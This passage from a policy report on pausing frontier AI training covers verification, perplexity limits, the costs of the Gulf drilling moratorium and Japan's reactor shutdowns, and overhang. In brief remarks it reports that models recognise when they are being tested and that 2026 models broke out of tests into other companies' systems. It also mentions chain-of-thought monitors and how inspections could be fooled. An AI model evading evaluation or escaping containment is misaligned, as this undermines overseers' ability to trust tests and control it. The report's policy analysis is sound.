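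Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms. Eight concern secret projects, and 12 concern known organisations such as OpenAI. Five check how declared chips are used, and three try to stop models, methods and data from spreading. He acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For instance, a world leader's announcement that secret research is a serious offence might deter people but would not show whether they obeyed.

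The mechanisms that could start soonest depend on people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, perhaps with asylum for the whistleblower's family. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, and the state has no right to refuse them. No country has yet requested such an inspection, so a similar power over AI laboratories might also go unused.

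For known organisations, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it appeared to contain banned research. Inspectors would have to be sure that all the relevant code went through the system and that nobody could trick it. AI companies already scan requests to their models for prohibited uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to scan for AI research too, but hard to prove to outsiders that every request was scanned.

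Inspectors could also make secret research less useful by reviewing all large training jobs for unfamiliar methods. A small hidden laboratory could develop a better training method, but it would want a large cluster to apply it, and using a monitored one would risk discovery. This check would work only while training was allowed under some conditions, and it would miss a violator with a large secret site. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

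Checks on research also intrude much further into people's lives than cameras on a loading dock. They could involve searches, monitoring software on work computers, and official review before publication. Scher warns that a government could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A halt limited to large training runs would avoid most of that danger, but continued research could make the limit less effective.

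### What should the rule measure?

The choice of rule determines what inspectors have to look for.

| What the rule limits | What inspectors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How many chips worked on a run, and for how long | Better methods produce more capability from the same compute |
| Type of work | Whether a job is training, inference or research | The categories overlap, and violators can disguise their work |
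| Elapsed time | Dates of jobs that use a particular model | The wait may be too long for one model and too short for another |
| Capability | How well a model performs on agreed tests | Someone has to build the model first, and tests can miss dangerous abilities |

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute as the main limit because regulators can measure it and act before a dangerous ability appears. Capability is closer to what people fear, though. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Scher cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a reassuring test result harder to trust.

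OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text that was not in their training data. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and a lower value is better. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

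where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69.

Pachocki published OpenAI's values, measured on parts of its internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main ones. The table converts them into typical probabilities, assuming natural logarithms as in the formula.

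| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began resolving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects |

OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to set limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and agree not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not specify the first limit or say when it might take effect. Sam Altman endorsed the proposal, but The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer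 had agreed to it.

A perplexity limit has some advantages for an inspector. Developers can measure perplexity at every checkpoint, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. The limit also would not become outdated the way a FLOP limit would, because the measurement would reflect any improvement in training methods that lowered perplexity.

Perplexity is a much weaker measure after pretraining. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came mainly from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, they could have made most of that progress without breaking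 the agreement.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and a model trained on a lot of code should do better on a test made from code. Measuring uncertainty per character would largely correct for the differences in tokens, but not for the differences in training data. An independent body could test every model on the same secret collection of text, though no single collection would be equally fair to all of them.

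The body would also have to know that it was testing the right model, since a developer over the limit could submit a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure hardware that runs only code approved by both sides and can show that the tested weights match those in use. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other companies' measurements aren't available. Until they publish comparable figures, nobody can tell whether a limit of 0.70 would stop all the leading developers at about the same time or stop one while its rivals kept training for months.

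## What does a halt cost, and how easily is it undone?

Even a halt that everyone obeys has a cost, and the government eventually has to let work resume. Economists have closely studied the cost of the 2010 drilling moratorium, and Japan's nuclear reactors show how hard restarting an industry can be.

### The price of the drilling moratorium

Within a week of the Interior Department's order, the oil industry was predicting huge job losses. *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Aldy, 2014) collects these forecasts, including one from an investment manager who thought an extended moratorium would eventually eliminate nearly a million jobs. At the time, the entire oil and gas industry in the Gulf states, including support services, employed about 110,000 people.

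A group of federal agencies published a much lower estimate that September, in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). They talked to rig operators and contractors, who had kept most of their crews because skilled workers would be expensive to replace, and had some of them doing maintenance. The agencies expected an average of 2,000 of the roughly 9,700 rig workers to lose their jobs or leave the Gulf Coast during the six months. They also expected operators to spend $1.8 billion less, which would hurt the businesses that supplied the rigs.

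To convert this into jobs, the agencies assumed that one job depends on $92,136 of spending. They then kept only 40–60% of the result, because the halt was temporary and clean-up work was bringing money into the region:

$1.8 billion ÷ $92,136 × (0.4 to 0.6) ≈ 8,000 to 12,000 jobs

*Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* objects that the low estimate comes mainly from this assumed percentage, and the agencies admitted that they could not specify it precisely. In *Gulf Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus*, Kreutzer (2010) argued that consistent reasoning would have given a much higher figure. But the economist Joseph Mason, who also warned of grave consequences, produced estimates close to the government's in the Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010).

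| Forecast | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | 30,000–46,000 on the Gulf Coast |
| Kreutzer | 20,000–40,000 |
| Interior Department, preliminary analysis | 23,000 on the Gulf Coast |
| Federal agencies, September 2010 | 8,000–12,000 on the Gulf Coast |
| Mason | 8,169 on the Gulf Coast, 12,046 nationwide |

The agencies noted that their forecast and the earlier ones assumed drilling would have continued as normal without the moratorium. But after the largest oil spill in American history, companies would almost certainly have slowed down anyway to check their equipment, so the forecasts probably include some losses caused by the spill rather than the moratorium.

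Aldy later measured the change in employment by comparing coastal counties with inland ones before and after the spill. In the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on offshore drilling, employment rose by 1.2% relative to the inland counties (95% interval 0.4 to 2%), though some of his other tests found no clear change. Along Florida's Gulf coast south of the Panhandle, employment fell by 2.7%. Nobody was drilling off Florida, so the likely cause is the spill, which kept tourists away.

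The Louisiana result doesn't mean the moratorium was free. BP said it had spent more than $8 billion on the spill response in the moratorium's first three months, while the agencies estimated that spending on deepwater drilling had fallen by about $1 billion. Aldy could measure only the combined effect, and he found some mixed evidence of job losses in the businesses that support drilling. If a government halted AI training before any disaster, there would be no clean-up spending to offset the losses.

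### Two years of slow permits

The government lifted the deepwater drilling moratorium in October 2010, but companies still needed a permit for each well, under stricter rules. Regulators approved one deepwater well in the first month, compared with a monthly average of six the year before, according to the Pelican Institute's *De Facto Moratorium Continues*. In January 2012, a New Orleans business group complained that deepwater permits were still more than 70% below their historical level, according to WWNO's *Business Complains Offshore Drilling Permits Still Stalled* (2012).

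According to Beaubouef's *Pace of deepwater permits continues to rise*, permits did not return to the earlier average until September 2012, almost two years after the moratorium ended. Even then, regulators took 113 days to approve an exploration or development plan, up from 61.

Of the 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, 41 were still there in September 2010. *Deepwater Drillers Slowly Move Rigs Away From Gulf* (Greenspan, 2011) reports that by the following March, drillers were moving some equipment to places like Brazil and West Africa because they could not get permits. The industry eventually recovered, going from a low of 12 working rigs of all kinds in July 2010 to a high of 63 in September 2013, according to Beaubouef. But some deepwater wells were by then taking about 30% longer to drill, partly because of stricter rules.

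Two companies blamed the government's restrictions when they went bankrupt. One was Seahawk Drilling, which filed for bankruptcy in February 2011 and planned to sell its 20 rigs for $105 million, according to CBS News' *Seahawk Drilling Seeks Bankruptcy, To Sell Assets*. Its rigs worked in shallow water, which the moratorium did not cover, although permits there had slowed too. Seahawk was already in trouble before the spill, with only five to seven rigs working at a time.

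ATP Oil & Gas is a stronger example of a company harmed by the halt. It had spent more than $1 billion, mostly borrowed, on infrastructure for wells that the government then stopped it from drilling, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Gulf of Mexico Operator ATP Oil & Gas Files for Bankruptcy*. It filed for bankruptcy in August 2012 with debts of $3.49 billion. gCaptain's *Drilling Moratorium Leads ATP to Chapter 11* (2012) notes that rising project costs had also hurt the company.

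### Japan's reactors

Japan had 54 nuclear reactors when the Fukushima accident began in March 2011. Operators shut down the surviving reactors one by one for routine inspections, rather than under one general order, and then could not get permission to restart them. By May 2012, none was running. Two later ran for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015.

By late 2026, 15 of Japan's reactors had restarted, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). More than 20 others have closed for good, and 17 could still return. In March, three of those 17 had initial approval from the regulator, six were under review, and the owners of eight had not applied, according to *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

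To restart a reactor, the owner must first satisfy a new regulator, which issued tougher rules on earthquakes and tsunamis in 2013. This has often meant building sea walls and backup power supplies. The owner then seeks the local governor's approval and waits for it, although the law does not require it. Courts have occasionally stopped reactors that had passed both steps.

The sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear plant owned by the same company as Fukushima Daiichi, restarted in January 2026 after almost 14 years offline. The regulator had approved the reactor's design in 2017, but then barred the company from running the plant for more than two years because of security failures. The governor approved the restart in November 2025, and the reactor began commercial operation in April 2026.

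Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident and 9% in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. During the long wait, the country burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. In 2019 the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died from the cold as a result than from the accident itself.

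Still, the caution has sometimes been justified. In 2026 it emerged that the owner of the Hamaoka plant had falsified data about earthquake resistance. The two reactors it wanted to restart were still shut at the time, and the company withdrew its application in September.

### What halting training would cost

A halt on AI training would put few people out of work at first. About 260 people worked on a typical deepwater drilling vessel in 2010, whereas a frontier pretraining run needs perhaps dozens. Most of those researchers would have other research to do, and developers would also keep earning money from existing models.

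A training run is also much easier to stop and restart. In 2010, drilling crews had to continue to a safe point and secure the well before they could stop. Training runs routinely stop and restart. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, yet the cluster spent more than 90% of that period on useful training. In a planned halt, engineers could save a checkpoint first and lose almost no progress.

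However, a checkpoint loses value as training methods improve. Suppose that after a one-year halt, better methods let a developer use a third of the original compute to train a model from scratch that is as good as the halted run would have produced. Starting again would then take less compute than finishing any run that was less than two-thirds complete, unless the new methods also worked on the old checkpoint.

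Idle equipment could cost far more than idle staff. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips unused for a year would waste about $1.75 billion. If the halt allowed other uses, developers would put most of their chips to other work, but perhaps at a lower price, because they would all be looking for customers at once.

A halt would most endanger companies that, like ATP, had borrowed to build something they then couldn't use as planned. Some Bitcoin miners, for example, have signed large contracts to provide AI computing. If a long halt reduced demand, a company that had borrowed against such a contract might be unable to repay its loans. As with drilling, a halt with a known, early end date would do less damage, since lenders and employers would be more willing to wait.

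A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors, but a halt that covered every developer would avoid most of this cost.

The largest cost of a halt might be the delay to the benefits of the next models, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it. If those benefits were worth $100 billion a year, an invented figure, a six-month delay would cost $50 billion, or $25 billion if other work made up for half of the lost progress.

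The agencies expected the drilling moratorium to reduce Gulf oil production by about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, roughly a thousandth of world output. They counted this oil as delayed rather than lost because companies could extract it later. A halt to AI training would likewise delay many of AI's benefits. But if it delays a new medicine by a year, people who die in that year never benefit from it.

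### The overhang argument

Some critics think a halt could make AI more dangerous after it ends. During the halt, factories keep making chips, chip designs improve and researchers find better training methods. Developers can't use any of this for a frontier run, so unused capacity, called an overhang, builds up. When the government lifts the halt, developers can use all of it at once, and the next models could be far more capable than the last.

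Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If chip building continues at the old rate, the largest possible run after a halt of t years would exceed the largest run before it by a factor of

5ᵗ

| Length of halt | Possible jump in compute |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 5 times |
| 2 years | 25 times |

GPT-4 and Grok 4 are two fivefold jumps apart. The jump after a one-year halt would therefore be large, but the jump after a delay like Anthropic's would be barely noticeable.

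These figures are probably too high. About a third of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, whose results would not appear suddenly because the runs take longer to finish. More and better chips account for roughly a threefold increase a year. If chip building also stopped during the halt, developers would have about the same hardware at the end as at the beginning, and the jump in compute would be close to zero.

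Better methods would add to the jump. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third in a year, the first run after a one-year halt could be equivalent to one with up to 15 times the compute of the largest run before the halt. If chip building had also stopped, it would be equivalent to one with about three times the compute of that earlier run.

Even in the worst case, the new models would be no more capable than the ones developers would have had by then without a halt. But developers might skip the models in between, which would have given researchers a chance to find new dangers while those dangers were still fairly small, and everyone else time to adapt.

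### Has it happened before?

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for overhang, which would appear as a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back towards the trend. He found no good example.

Land speed records came closest to returning to their old trend after a halt, but didn't quite reach it. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds rose very quickly over the next two years, but the growth soon stopped again. Few people had spent much money on the problem, so the long wait for a jet car may be weak evidence about an industry with billions to invest.

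Heninger suggests that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented workers also leave a banned field, and suppliers invest less when they lose a major customer. The last point applies well to AI chips, since AI companies are among the largest buyers.

A reader commenting on the essay proposed warships between the world wars as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the main naval powers, but aircraft continued to improve. Once the United States entered World War II, it built aircraft carriers rapidly, and the reader calculated that its carrier strength grew about eightfold by 1945.

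Heninger found figures that seemed to show overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He then decided that the data were too unreliable to use. He also thought that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, and another commenter argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. The war seems to explain the timing much better than the end of the treaty does, since the treaty limits had expired at the end of 1936, five years before Pearl Harbor.

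The nuclear testing moratorium is a better candidate. When it ended in 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing at a rapid pace, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. This suggests that halting one step can leave work to build up for later, though the burst of tests was not necessarily a jump in capability.

Heninger's failure to find examples is some evidence against overhang, but not very strong. Governments have rarely stopped a technology while its main input was improving quickly, so he had few cases to find.

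### Would a pause backfire?

Overhang is one part of a broader argument that a pause would make AI less safe. Researchers learn how to control models by working with them, finding faults and trying again. If a halt limits them to old models, they may solve problems that newer models don't have. Supporters point out that safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study before 2020, and that much of their theory from that time turned out to be of little use. A halt could also move development to countries that take less care. If the halt ended suddenly, researchers would have little experience relevant to the much stronger models they would face.

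Researchers today have much more to study than those before 2020 did. Models in 2026 have broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, and nobody has yet shown that developers can reliably prevent this. Researchers would probably learn a good deal about controlling the next models from a year spent studying existing ones, although they might learn less in a second or third year.

The best reply to the overhang part is that the government need not lift the halt all at once. It could set a limit at the size of the largest earlier run and raise it by 50% every 90 days, provided that developers had met agreed safety conditions. The limit would then grow by

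1.5^(365/90) ≈ 5.2 times a year

After a one-year halt, the size of training runs would grow at about the old rate, without a sudden jump. Runs would stay about a year behind where they would otherwise have been.

Critics of a pause doubt that governments would follow such a careful schedule. They expect a rushed or haphazard end, perhaps because a rival country is catching up. The schedule would also leave developers with more chips than they were allowed to use for one run, so inspectors would have to keep checking long after the halt officially ended. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came back in stages, but Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect staged reopening.

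A pause could therefore backfire, but mainly if it were long, allowed chip building to continue and ended suddenly. A government that planned the restart before it ordered the halt could avoid most of the danger.

### What makes a halt last

The halts in the Gulf and in Japan lasted mainly because each restart needed approval. After the Interior Department lifted its moratorium, drilling companies still had to wait for permits. Japanese reactor owners need approval from the regulator and, in practice, the governor, so either official body can prolong the shutdown by doing nothing.

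Training has no such barrier today. If a temporary ban on training expired, developers could resume the same day without asking anyone. A law could require approval for each large run, and the halt would then continue until an official was willing to approve one.

Physical halts also become harder to undo the longer they last. Rigs leave, crews find other jobs, and the owner of an ageing reactor may decide that upgrading it is no longer worthwhile. Some of this would happen in AI too. Chips would become outdated, and if a halt lasted for years, investors might put their money elsewhere and students might choose other careers. But in a short halt, developers would keep their staff, data centres and checkpoints, and their methods might even improve.

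The public can also see when a physical industry restarts. Nobody can secretly switch on a large nuclear reactor connected to the grid, so opponents have time to go to court or put pressure on the governor. An AI developer could resume training from a saved checkpoint without anyone outside the company noticing, unless inspectors were already in place.

Chip production is the part of AI most like a physical industry in this respect. If a halt stopped the construction of new chip factories, the companies would need years to make up for it, even if the government reversed the decision the next day. Such a halt would last longer and leave less of an overhang, but it would also be much more expensive, and a government that ordered it by mistake could not easily undo it.
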